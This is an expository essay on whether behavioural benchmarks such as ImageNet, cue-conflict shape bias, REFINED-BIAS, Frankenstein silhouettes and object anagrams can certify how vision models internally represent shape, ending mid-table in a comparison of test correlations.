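# Can behavioural benchmarks certify the internal representations of vision models?

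## What do a benchmark, a representation and a certificate mean for a vision model?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a prediction about it, most often a label such as "wolf". Researchers usually compare vision models using behavioural benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs on which a model is scored only on its outputs. The best known, ImageNet, consists of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and the score is the share of photographs that a model labels correctly. People often want to conclude more from a good score, for example that the model recognises objects by their shape, or that it encodes their shape internally in some definite form. Whether a score can support such a conclusion depends on how the model gets from the image to the label.

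### From image to label

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a family of convolutional networks that still serves as a reference point. Suppose the 50-layer version receives a photograph of a wolf, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 64 small filters, each seven pixels square, across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights (numbers fixed by training) and adds up the products. The network then rescales the total and replaces any negative result with zero. The resulting number is an activation, the value that a unit inside the network produces for a given input. The 64 filters produce 64 grids of 112 by 112 activations, about 800,000 numbers for one photograph.

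Later layers apply their filters to these grids instead of to pixels, so their units respond to larger parts of the photograph. The grids shrink to seven positions on a side, while their number grows to 2,048. The network then averages each final grid over its 49 positions, and a last layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 scores, one for each category. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable category is the label. The averaging step discards where in the final grid a response arose, but the network can still use the arrangement of parts, because a single late unit can respond to how several parts lie relative to one another.

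A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, as Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. With patches 16 pixels on a side, the wolf photograph becomes a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. ViT-Base, the smallest of their three models, maps each patch to a list of 768 numbers and adds a position embedding, a learned list of numbers tied to that place in the grid. The embeddings are needed because a transformer block by itself ignores the order of the patches, as *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) explains. At the start of training, the embeddings contain no information about the image's two-dimensional layout, and the network has to learn every spatial relation between patches from examples.

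The lists then pass through twelve layers. Each layer begins with attention, which updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, and ends with a small network that processes each list separately. Attention lets an ear at the top of the photograph affect the list for a paw at the bottom from the first layer on. One additional list, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information through attention. The classification head, which computes the scores, receives only the class token's final state.

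Each of these steps produces activations. In ViT-Base, the lists alone contain about 150,000 numbers after each layer, or 1.8 million across all twelve layers. A benchmark records one label per image, and usually only whether that label was right. Two models can therefore get the same mark for the wolf even if their activations are quite different.

### Three claims about a wolf

Suppose the model answers "wolf". Someone might claim that the answer is correct, that it depends on how the wolf's parts are arranged, or that the model encodes that arrangement in a particular way. Evidence for one claim is not enough to establish the next, although it is easy to move from one to the other.

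A local feature is a property of a small patch of an image, such as the texture of fur or a short edge. It can also be a shape, such as the pointed tip of an ear. Configural shape is the arrangement of an object's parts relative to one another. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, count as configural any computation in which the precise arrangement of parts affects how a system represents an object's appearance or identity. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) drew this contrast between local and configural shape for the networks of its day, which seemed able to encode short edge segments and the relations between them but showed little sensitivity to how the pieces fit together as a whole.

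A correct label is weak evidence that a model used the arrangement of an object's parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network, BagNet, that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. It computes evidence for each category from each small patch separately, then averages the evidence over the image. Five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Yet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it placed the right category among its top five guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Some of its evidence had little to do with the object. For example, it often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often pose for photographs holding the tench they have caught.

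To show that a model's answer depends on how the parts of an image are arranged, one has to rearrange the same parts and see whether the answer changes. This is still a behavioural test, but it is more informative than testing on ordinary photographs. Doshi and colleagues used pairs of images in which the same sixteen tiles form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Two vision transformers differed greatly on this test despite having nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The one with 76.35 per cent accuracy on ImageNet named both images correctly in 23.61 per cent of the pairs, while the one with 74.96 per cent did so in 77.78 per cent.

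Even a perfect result on such pairs would not show how the model encodes the animal's shape, which is a fact about its activations. One network might encode the positions of ears, muzzle and legs as separate quantities, another might use a single template of the whole outline, and a third might record which part falls in which cell of the patch grid. All three could label the wolf and the elephant correctly, and they might give different answers only when the animal turns its head or moves to a corner of the frame.

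### Information that is present, usable or used

A representation here is the way a network's activations carry information about the input that later stages can use. Researchers also use the word in looser and stricter senses, and some of their disagreements come from these differences in meaning. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the usages into three levels.

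At Level 1, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, meaning that the two are statistically dependent. This standard is so low that almost any layer of almost any network meets it. The pixels of the wolf photograph already carry all the information the network can get from it about how the wolf's parts are arranged, and processing can at best preserve that information.

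Level 2 adds usability. The information must be relevant to the system's goals, be in a format that a later stage could plausibly use, or both. The standard example of useful information in an unusable format is the retina's output, which contains the identity of the object in view, but so tangled with other information that no simple readout can recover it. To test for a usable format, researchers commonly train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, and measure how accurate it is on new images. Unlike Level 1, this test requires an assumption about how powerful the probe may be. Most researchers choose a linear probe, which can only weight and add activations. A sufficiently complex probe could do the recognising itself, so its success would reveal little about the format.

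At Level 3 the network must use the information, so that the state has a causal effect on later processing or on the output. A probe cannot establish this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. The usual test is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations that carry the information and check whether the output changes as expected.

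Usable information can go unused in vision models too. Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026), in *Semantic Apertures*, made composite images in which an opening shaped like one object, as if someone had wiped it into a fogged mirror, reveals an unrelated scene. DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned its features without labels, named 92.8 per cent of the original photographs correctly and 6.1 per cent of the composites. Even with its choices cut to the 100 categories in the test, it reached only 15.0 per cent. Vadaei and colleagues then left the network as it was and trained a new linear classifier on its activations for composites made from other photographs. The new classifier scored 36.4 per cent. Some information about the category was therefore sitting in the activations, in a simple format, and DINOv2's own classifier had failed to extract it. A low benchmark score would have suggested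 that the information was missing. (Whether it was purely information about shape is less clear, and Vadaei and colleagues do not claim so.)

Each level thus requires a new kind of evidence: first a statistical dependence, then a readout of limited power, then a causal effect. Baker and colleagues insist that the later levels are no more correct than the earlier ones, and that the levels are not strictly nested. Behaviour alone can sometimes support a conclusion about use. If a frog snaps at a cardboard cutout just as it snaps at a worm, its prey detection probably relies on features the two share, unless the cutout has triggered some other mechanism. The tile-swapping test uses the same kind of inference.

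Showing that a model uses certain activations does not establish what they encode. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small dark moving spots and mediates snapping at prey. They still dispute whether its activity represents "frog food" or "small moving objects", and in what format. Similarly, if a vision model's "wolf" label depends on a set of activations, researchers still need experiments that distinguish between candidate encodings to learn exactly what those activations encode about the wolf.

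### What a certificate adds

All of this is evidence, but one can have a lot of it without knowing how often evidence of that quality misleads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a procedure that has at most a stated probability of asserting a claim falsely, whatever network is being tested. The investigator has to say beforehand what the claim is, what would make it false, and how large a risk of a false assertion is acceptable. A later section gives the formal definition.

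Rival features are easy to overlook. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) imagine a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of an apple. They measure how sensitive a response r is to a feature s by the ratio I(s;r)/H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s;r) is how much knowing the response reduces it. A ratio of 1 means that the response identifies ripeness without error. But if every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response that tracks only colour will also score 1. Experimenters will discover the mistake only if they consider colour as a rival and include apples that are green and ripe. Similarly, a probe meant to detect configural shape may tell intact wolves from scrambled ones by the broken edges where the tiles meet.

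The bound on error matters because ordinary estimates are unreliable near a threshold. He and colleagues examined claims that a small set of attention heads, the units that carry out attention, is enough to produce a language model's answer more often than a stated threshold. The common practice is to estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimate exceeds the threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice accepted the claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000. These errors are roughly as expected, because an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of three points if the true rate is 90 per cent, and searching through many candidate sets makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The certificates, with an allowed error of 5 per cent, passed no such claim in 3,600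 audits. The same statistical problem arises for vision models, though the percentages may differ.

The 5 per cent describes the procedure over many uses, so it does not make any single certified claim 95 per cent likely to be true. The guarantee also covers only the claim as declared. For example, a certificate that the network's answer depends on certain activations does not show whether those activations encode an outline or a list of parts.

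### Why anyone would want one

The most practical reason to know what a model uses to classify images is to predict how it will perform on new ones. A model that identifies tench by detecting fingers will do well on any benchmark full of anglers holding their catch, but may fail on a fish in a river. If river photographs are available, it is easier to test the model on them directly. Knowing what the model uses becomes valuable when nobody can list in advance the images it will be given.

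Scientists who treat networks as models of human vision have a different reason to care about the encoding itself. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, compared people with recent convolutional networks and vision transformers on three tests of geometric shape perception. Earlier work had suggested that people rely in part on something like a symbolic language of geometry. A network could conceivably match people's answers without anything of the kind, and it would then predict human behaviour while being a wrong model of how humans produce it. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* (2024) says a key criticism of deep networks in neuroscience is that their good performance may be deceptive.

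Engineers who want to adapt a model to a new task can often rely on a weaker certificate. Baker and colleagues observe that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new purpose, requires only that the right information be present in a usable format, whether or not the original model ever used it. In a small example of this, a new classifier on DINOv2's unchanged activations more than doubled the score on the composites. An engineer in that position would want a certificate that information about arrangement is usable, and could ignore whether the model's present answers depend on it.

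## What do shape-bias and silhouette tests measure?

One way to test whether a model relies on an object's shape or its texture is to remove the texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using black silhouettes and drawings made of edges. Four convolutional networks were much less accurate than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was larger on the edge drawings. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because the test images were so unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made more natural-looking images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. This test became the most widely used measure of whether a model relies on shape.

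### The cue-conflict test

The images combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures. The objects are on white backgrounds and fall into 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle, with ten photographs and three textures per category. A texture might be elephant skin, or many bottles packed side by side. Geirhos and colleagues kept only source pictures that all four networks labelled correctly, so that any errors on the combined images would come from the conflict between shape and texture.

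They combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's responses to it meet two conditions. The activations at each position must resemble those for the object photograph, which preserves the outline. The correlations between the network's filters, pooled over the whole image, must resemble those for the texture. Pooling discards where each response occurred, so when a cat is combined with elephant skin, the wrinkles spread over the cat without the elephant's outline. The procedure yielded 1,280 images. For a tabby cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent.

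People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then picked one of the 16 categories. Their instructions told them that there was no right answer. Shape bias is then

shape bias = S / (S + T),

where S is the number of images labelled with the shape's category and T the number labelled with the texture's. Answers that match neither drop out. People scored 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

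Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias was 81 per cent, and they concluded that it had learned a "shape-based representation". They had some independent evidence that classifying the stylised pictures takes more than local features. A BagNet confined to patches nine pixels wide placed the right category in its top five for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0 per cent of stylised ones, even after training on them. So the new ResNet-50 had plausibly learned to combine information over larger areas, but the BagNet result is much stronger evidence of this than the shape-bias score.

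A low shape-bias score is evidence against the hypothesis that a network's labels follow an object's shape when texture conflicts with it. The network might still encode shape well but give texture more weight when choosing a label. A network could get a high score by matching an object's whole outline, or by detecting a feature such as pointed ears, which are still visible in an image of a cat with an elephant's skin texture. It could also score high because it recognises textures poorly.

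### A higher score without better shape recognition

Suppose a network labels 200 of 1,000 cue-conflict images by shape, 600 by texture and 200 as something else. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25 per cent. If damage to the network then changes 550 of the texture answers, and no others, to labels that match neither shape nor texture, its shape bias becomes 200/250, or 80 per cent. The score has risen from roughly that of an ordinary ResNet-50 to roughly that of the stylised one, although the network still recognises the shape in the same 200 images.

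Models with very different accuracy can also have the same shape-bias ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8 per cent shape accuracy and 2 per cent texture accuracy gets the same shape bias as one with 80 and 20 per cent. Low accuracies like these are common on the cue-conflict images. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the top answer matched the shape 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent. When they restricted the choice to the benchmark's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent, so about half the answers still matched neither and were left out of the ratio.

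Doshi and colleagues showed that changing only the images can easily change a network's shape-bias score. In the original images, the conflicting texture covers both the object and the background. They tested 86 networks on a version that masks the background texture, leaving the elephant-skinned cat on a blank background. The cat's outline is the same in both versions, but shape bias rose consistently and substantially, even on a variant of the score that corrects for how accurately each network recognises shape. Masking raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylised pictures does.

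A blank background may make the outline easier to find, so the networks may really have used shape more once the texture was gone. The masking result does not exclude this, but it does mean that a shape-bias score depends partly on the backgrounds of the test images, which makes the stylised network's rise from 22 to 81 per cent harder to interpret. Doshi and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most affected a stylised ResNet-50's decisions. These were often small fragments rich in texture rather than the whole object.

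A network that labels one image by its shape and gets every other image wrong has a shape bias of 100 per cent. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) make this point in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* and propose an index computed from activations instead. A network gains points if its activations change little when an object moves, turns or changes size, and loses points if they also change little when the image is cut into a grid and the pieces are shuffled. Stylised training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.214 to 0.814, but its score on this index only from 0.242 to 0.250, where 1 would be perfect. The small increase is more informative than the low values, which are debatable because a network loses points for encoding which way up an object is, and that is hardly a defect in a representation of shape. Stylised training also did little to improve networks' scores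 on object anagrams, the rearranged tiles that show a wolf or an elephant.

### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to style transfer, which doesn't control how much of each source image remains. In one cue-conflict image, elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable, so a network's failure to identify the keyboard is not good evidence that it is biased towards texture.

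Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For each image, a network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet labels and scores 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label, so second place scores 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. If the damaged network in the invented example were tested this way, its texture sensitivity would fall and its shape sensitivity would not change.

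To check that the images were recognisable, Kim and colleagues recruited 88 people, who each classified 100 images, half by shape and half by texture. They measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the REFINED-BIAS images, kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. For the cue-conflict images, it was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. If people often cannot tell what the texture is, T will be small for them too, and their shape bias score of 95.9 per cent will be high for a reason that has little to do with preferring shape.

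Kim and colleagues also found a real case that resembles the invented one. They progressively reduced the numerical precision of trained ResNets from 32 bits to 2. As precision fell, ImageNet accuracy also fell, but the shape preference measured on cue-conflict images rose. On REFINED-BIAS, sensitivity to both shape and texture declined. It seems very unlikely that coarse rounding made these networks better at recognising shape.

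Some of the other evidence for REFINED-BIAS is less convincing. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 to see whether each training method shifted preference in the direction they expected. They expected adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small input changes designed to fool it, to favour neither shape nor texture. REFINED-BIAS showed no significant shift, while cue conflict showed a large one towards shape, and they count this in favour of their benchmark. But the result supports REFINED-BIAS only if their expectation is correct. A reader who thinks adversarial training does push networks towards shape could conclude that cue conflict is the better test.

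Low shape sensitivity is evidence that a network can't name these objects from their geometry, provided it can handle such stripped-down pictures at all. Convolutional networks named 46 per cent of the shape images correctly on average, so many evidently can. High shape sensitivity doesn't show that a network represents an object's overall shape, because Kim and colleagues define shape to include local geometry. An iPod and a comic book are both rectangles, so a network has to tell them apart by the smaller structures inside them. A network could do well by recognising the hands of a clock or the narrow waist of an hourglass, without representing how the parts fit together.

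### Silhouettes with one half reversed

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested for configural shape by rearranging the parts of animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves, so that an animal's head might end up above its hind legs. They called the results "Frankensteins". The data Baker (2022) deposited under the title *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* cover whole, fragmented and Frankenstein conditions. A fragmented condition is a useful control because any cut can spoil recognition by breaking the outline, whether or not the parts are in the wrong places.

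Accounts differ on which half was flipped. Doshi and colleagues say it was the bottom half, while Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) say it was the top half in *MindSet*, a collection of 30 psychological experiments for testing networks. The two versions are mirror images, so the difference doesn't matter.

Biscione and colleagues report that people do much worse on such images than on intact silhouettes, while networks typically do about equally well on both. Elder concluded, in York University's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), that deep convolutional networks, unlike people, do not see objects through configural shape perception.

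Unlike in most benchmarks, a drop in accuracy on this test indicates sensitivity, in this case to arrangement. If a network still gives the right label after the flip, its label probably does not depend on how the two halves are positioned relative to each other. The arrangement could still be present in the activations but unused, like the category information in DINOv2. Accuracy on the whole silhouettes also needs to be checked, because if a network can barely recognise those, its accuracy cannot fall much even if it is sensitive to arrangement.

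A network whose accuracy fell would pass the test, but the drop could have several explanations. The network might compare the silhouette with a template of the whole animal, or encode the position of the legs relative to the head. It might also depend on a few contours near the middle of the body that the cut destroys. The fragmented condition helps test this last explanation only if its cuts damage the same contours.

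Doshi and colleagues object that the flip does nothing to a symmetric shape, and that black-and-white silhouettes can obscure subtle differences in arrangement. A turtle seen from above, for instance, looks much the same after the flip, so even a perfect judge of configural shape should still call it a turtle. Samet, Kahlon and colleagues (2025), in *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition*, provide evidence that the flip's effect varies between shapes. They recorded electrical brain activity in 30 people while showing them intact and Frankenstein silhouettes. For shapes where the flip strongly impaired recognition, the brain responded differently to the two versions, with a peak at about 350 milliseconds. They found no such difference for shapes where the flip mattered little.

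The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the drop in accuracy as a score, because the size of the drop depends on how many near-symmetric animals the set contains. It matters less for the original comparison between people and networks. Symmetric shapes would shrink the drop for both, and people's accuracy still fell sharply.

Biscione and colleagues deliberately left human scores out of their collection of such experiments. They warn that supplying scores to match could encourage researchers to compete on a single dataset when they should be designing varied experiments. For example, a developer could train a network to reject Frankenstein silhouettes by the kink at the waist, and it would pass the test without any other sensitivity to how the parts are arranged.

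### Outlines in pieces

People can also recognise an object when most of its outline is missing, apparently by linking the remaining pieces into a continuous contour. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this in 50 people and 1,038 models. They took pictures of 48 everyday objects in 12 categories and replaced the outlines with small elements, at nine levels of density. Half the participants saw dots, and the other half saw short line segments that followed the direction of the outline. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds. Guessing would give 8.33 per cent correct.

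People reached 50 per cent accuracy with about a third of the elements present. The models' accuracy depended on how their answers were read out. Lonnqvist and colleagues first used the models' own ImageNet labels, then trained a new linear classifier on each model's second-to-last layer with 120 fragmented images. At the highest density, their fitted curves give accuracies of about 83 per cent for people, 44 per cent for models with the new classifier and 15 per cent for models with their own labels. Much of the models' failure therefore lay in the final step from activations to label, but a large gap between models and people remained even after the new classifier was trained on fragmented images.

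Most models did about as well as people on complete line contours but failed when the contours had gaps, so unfamiliar images are a less plausible explanation for failure here than in the silhouette tests. This failure counts against the hypothesis that a network represents outlines in a form that survives gaps. With the new classifier, it also counts against the hypothesis that the second-to-last layer contains this information in a format that a linear readout can learn from 120 examples.

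OpenAI's GPT-4o, however, came close to human accuracy without additional training. Among the other models, the number of training images was the best predictor of success, with a correlation of 0.81, and architecture mattered comparatively little. Lonnqvist and colleagues emphasise that both people and models did better with line segments than with dots. They call this an integration bias and take it as a sign that both link the pieces into contours. The bias grew with the size of the training set, and models trained specifically on contour integration acquired a stronger shape bias than models trained for shape.

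Segments may have an advantage over dots simply because each segment has an orientation. A network that recorded which orientations occur in each region of the image, without linking one segment to the next, would also do better with segments. To separate the two hypotheses, one could preserve the orientations in each region and disturb only their alignment. Rotating each segment in place by a random amount would be a weaker test, because it would also change which orientations occur in each region.

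### When models beat people for different reasons

Many newer models name plain silhouettes more accurately than people do, although the tests so far suggest that networks are worse than people at using shape. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on Gestalt grouping, the human tendency to organise parts into wholes. Three of their four tasks concern colour or the similarity of objects. The fourth reuses silhouettes in the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test and the recorded answers of ten people. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than those people on this task.

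Athreya and Malladi also asked whether the models made mistakes on the same silhouettes as people. Some overlap is inevitable. If a person and a model are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right on 64 per cent of images and both be wrong on 4 per cent, so their successes and failures will coincide on 68 per cent. Error consistency measures the overlap beyond this:

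κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

If the two coincided on 84 per cent of images, κ would be (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.5. The ceiling is the average κ between pairs of people.

Only four of the 34 more accurate models reached that ceiling, all of them closed commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency. The other 30 had a median of 78 per cent of the ceiling, so their errors still resembled people's considerably. Accuracy was nevertheless a poor guide to consistency, as the two measures ranked 37 per cent of all pairs of models in opposite orders. SigLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors. CLIP, an older model of the same general kind, was about as accurate as people and came close to the ceiling. Because the test used only 80 silhouettes and ten observers, small differences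 between individual models are not very reliable.

Low error consistency is evidence against a model recognising silhouettes by the same process as people, since the same process should have trouble with the same images. The model could still represent configural shape in a different way. High consistency is weaker evidence of a shared process than it looks, because some silhouettes are nearly featureless and almost any method would fail to recognise them. Athreya and Malladi themselves say that agreement with people does not imply human-like internal mechanisms.

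*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* suggests how a model can outperform people by different means. It compares how people and networks recognise objects from familiar and unfamiliar viewpoints. People used cues to three-dimensional structure to recognise objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. Networks further trained with all their weights adjustable needed only the bounding contour, even though that training included only familiar viewpoints, and they did better than people on these images. The model that behaved most like people was a vision transformer in which further training changed only the final decision layer. It named 95 per cent of the three-dimensional shapes and 84 per cent of the flat ones, while people named 92 and 87 per cent.

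## What does it take to recognise both images of an object anagram?

Both arrangements of an object anagram's 16 tiles show a recognisable animal. A network shows sensitivity to arrangement by getting both right, whereas on the flipped silhouettes it does so by losing accuracy.

### Making one set of tiles show two animals

Doshi and colleagues made their anagrams with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step the network receives the current image and a text prompt, and predicts which part of the image is noise. To make one image match two prompts, they adapted a technique that Daniel Geng, Inbum Park and Andrew Owens introduced in *Visual Anagrams* (2023).

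For a wolf and an elephant, the process starts with a noise image z, 64 pixels on a side, and a random rearrangement of its 16 tiles. The network predicts the noise in z, given a prompt for a wolf. The program then rearranges the tiles of z, and the network predicts the noise again, given a prompt for an elephant. Next, the program moves the tiles of the second prediction back to their original places, so that both predictions describe the same pixels, and adds the two:

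ε = ε(z, wolf) + Π⁻¹[ε(Π(z), elephant)],

where Π rearranges the tiles and Π⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement. (The published formula has the first animal's prompt in both terms, evidently a misprint.) Removing a little of ε makes z look slightly more like a wolf, and the rearranged z slightly more like an elephant. After many steps, the tiles suit both. A second round of diffusion produces a version 256 pixels on a side, which the program cuts into 16 tiles of 64 by 64 pixels.

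This works because a diffusion model learns from images with independent Gaussian noise at every pixel, and shuffling the pixels does not change the statistics of that noise. The model can therefore still handle the rearranged image. The same is true of any orthogonal transformation, one that preserves lengths and angles when we treat the image as a list of numbers. *Visual Anagrams* includes examples with randomly chosen orthogonal transformations, although people cannot make sense of the transformed images.

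Every prompt asks for a painting "with simple black paint texture on a grey background". Otherwise the same tiles would have to depict both grey elephant skin and wolf fur.

### Scoring a pair

The benchmark has 72 pairs, one for each ordered choice of two different animals from a list of nine: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Most of the networks choose among the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so Doshi and colleagues give each animal the score of its highest-scoring category and count the animal with the highest score as the answer. They are lenient about species. "Tiger", for example, covers eight categories of wild cat, including the lion.

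The Configural Shape Score, or CSS, is the share of pairs in which a model names both images correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′].

Here N is the number of pairs, xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two images of pair i, yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the animals they show, and f gives the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Someone guessing at random among the nine animals would pass a pair with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or 1.2 per cent. On average, they would pass slightly less than one pair in 72.

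Doshi and colleagues also tested people, who saw all 144 images in random order. Each image appeared for 750 milliseconds, followed by 500 milliseconds of noise, and participants then picked one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues call this a small-scale experiment and its result an approximate baseline. They plot the human score as a dashed line without giving the figure or the number of participants, so it is hard to judge their remark that the best models approach human level.

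### Why a model that ignores order scores zero

Call a model order-blind if its answer depends only on which tiles an image contains, and not on where they are. Its answer then has the form

f(x) = g(T(x)),

where T(x) is the collection of tiles in image x and g can be any function at all. The two images of a pair contain the same tiles, so T(x) = T(x′), and therefore f(x) = f(x′). But the correct labels y and y′ differ. One answer cannot match both, so the model fails the pair. This holds for every pair, so the CSS of an order-blind model is exactly zero, however well it recognises individual tiles.

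A model that ignores the order of the tiles could still name half of the images correctly, by answering "wolf" to both the wolf and the elephant. Its CSS would be zero, which is lower than the 1/81 expected from a random guesser, who can give two different answers to the same tiles. A test of whether a network ignores order should therefore compare its score with zero, not with 1/81. If a network always gives the same answer to the same image, naming both images of a single pair correctly would show that it doesn't ignore order.

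However, the proof assumes that the network receives the same tiles both times, which is not the case in the procedure that Doshi and colleagues describe. They assemble the tiles on a canvas of 256 by 256 pixels, then crop each image to the central 224 by 224, which removes 16 pixels from every side. The four middle tiles stay whole, the four corner tiles lose 44 per cent of their area, and the other eight lose a quarter. A tile that sits in the middle of the wolf and in a corner of the elephant is therefore complete in one image and trimmed in the other. If the rearrangement is random, an average of only 2.25 of the 16 tiles keep exactly the same part in both images.

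An order-blind model could in principle exploit this, for example if the tip of an ear survives in the wolf image but not in the elephant image. I­n practice, much of what the crop removes is probably grey background, and trimming is a very unlikely explanation for dozens of passes. But the exact zero no longer follows, and neither does the conclusion from a single pass. Shrinking each tile to 56 pixels before assembling the images would make them fit into 224 pixels and restore the proof. (One passage in the paper also mentions rotating the tiles. The formal definition only moves them, and the proof needs that to be accurate too.)

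### How 86 networks scored

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table gives some of their scores, converted into numbers of pairs.

| Network | Trained on | Pairs passed, of 72 | CSS (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | labelled images | 4 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50 | labelled images | 12 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled images | 17 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 44 | 61.1 |
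| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 56 | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with captions | 56 | 77.8 |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but their CSS differs by more than sampling error can plausibly explain. If we treat the 72 pairs as a random sample of anagrams made in this way, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their CSS are about 15 to 35 per cent and 67 to 86 per cent. DINOv2-B/14 is the most accurate of these three networks on ImageNet, at 84.1 per cent, but it passed 12 fewer pairs than SigLIP, so higher ImageNet accuracy doesn't guarantee a higher CSS.

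Intervals this wide make it hard to rank networks with similar scores. Doshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, which narrowed the intervals to between two and three percentage points on either side. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the old and new scores correlated at 0.99. This is good evidence that the measurement is stable for anagrams from this diffusion model, but it provides little evidence about whether the ranking would hold for other kinds of picture.

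A vision transformer depends heavily on its position embeddings in this test. After the crop, the seams between tiles fall on the borders between ViT-B/16's patches, so apart from the trimming, only the embeddings distinguish the wolf from the elephant. The standard supervised version learns an embedding for each absolute position and passed 17 pairs. Doshi and colleagues also tested five supervised variants with other schemes, most of which encode the patches' relative positions, and these passed between 28 and 38. If training was otherwise the same, changing how the network encodes position alone roughly doubled its score.

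These variants also complicate the later summary in *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) that supervised vision transformers fail the test even when they match other models in accuracy. The best variant passed only six fewer pairs than DINOv2-B/14. Even the standard ViT-B/16 passed 17 pairs, while an order-blind model would have passed none.

Low scores are ambiguous, because a network might just be bad at recognising the black-paint animals, which look unlike photographs. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with a poor CSS can classify single anagram images. But suppose a network names 49 per cent of the images correctly, and its success on one image of a pair is unrelated to its success on the other. It will then pass about 24 per cent of the pairs, roughly the score of the supervised ViT-B/16. An order-blind network could have the same accuracy on single images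 and pass no pairs. Separating general difficulty from insensitivity to arrangement would require knowing how often a network gave the same answer to both images, which the CSS does not include.

### Agreement with other shape tests

The CSS has a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias (in the accuracy-corrected version), so the two share about 41 per cent of their variance. Training a network to resist adversarial attacks, or keeping only the most active units in each layer, raised its shape bias but left its CSS roughly unchanged.

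Doshi and colleagues compared both scores with four other tests:

| Test | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy images | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object over its background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
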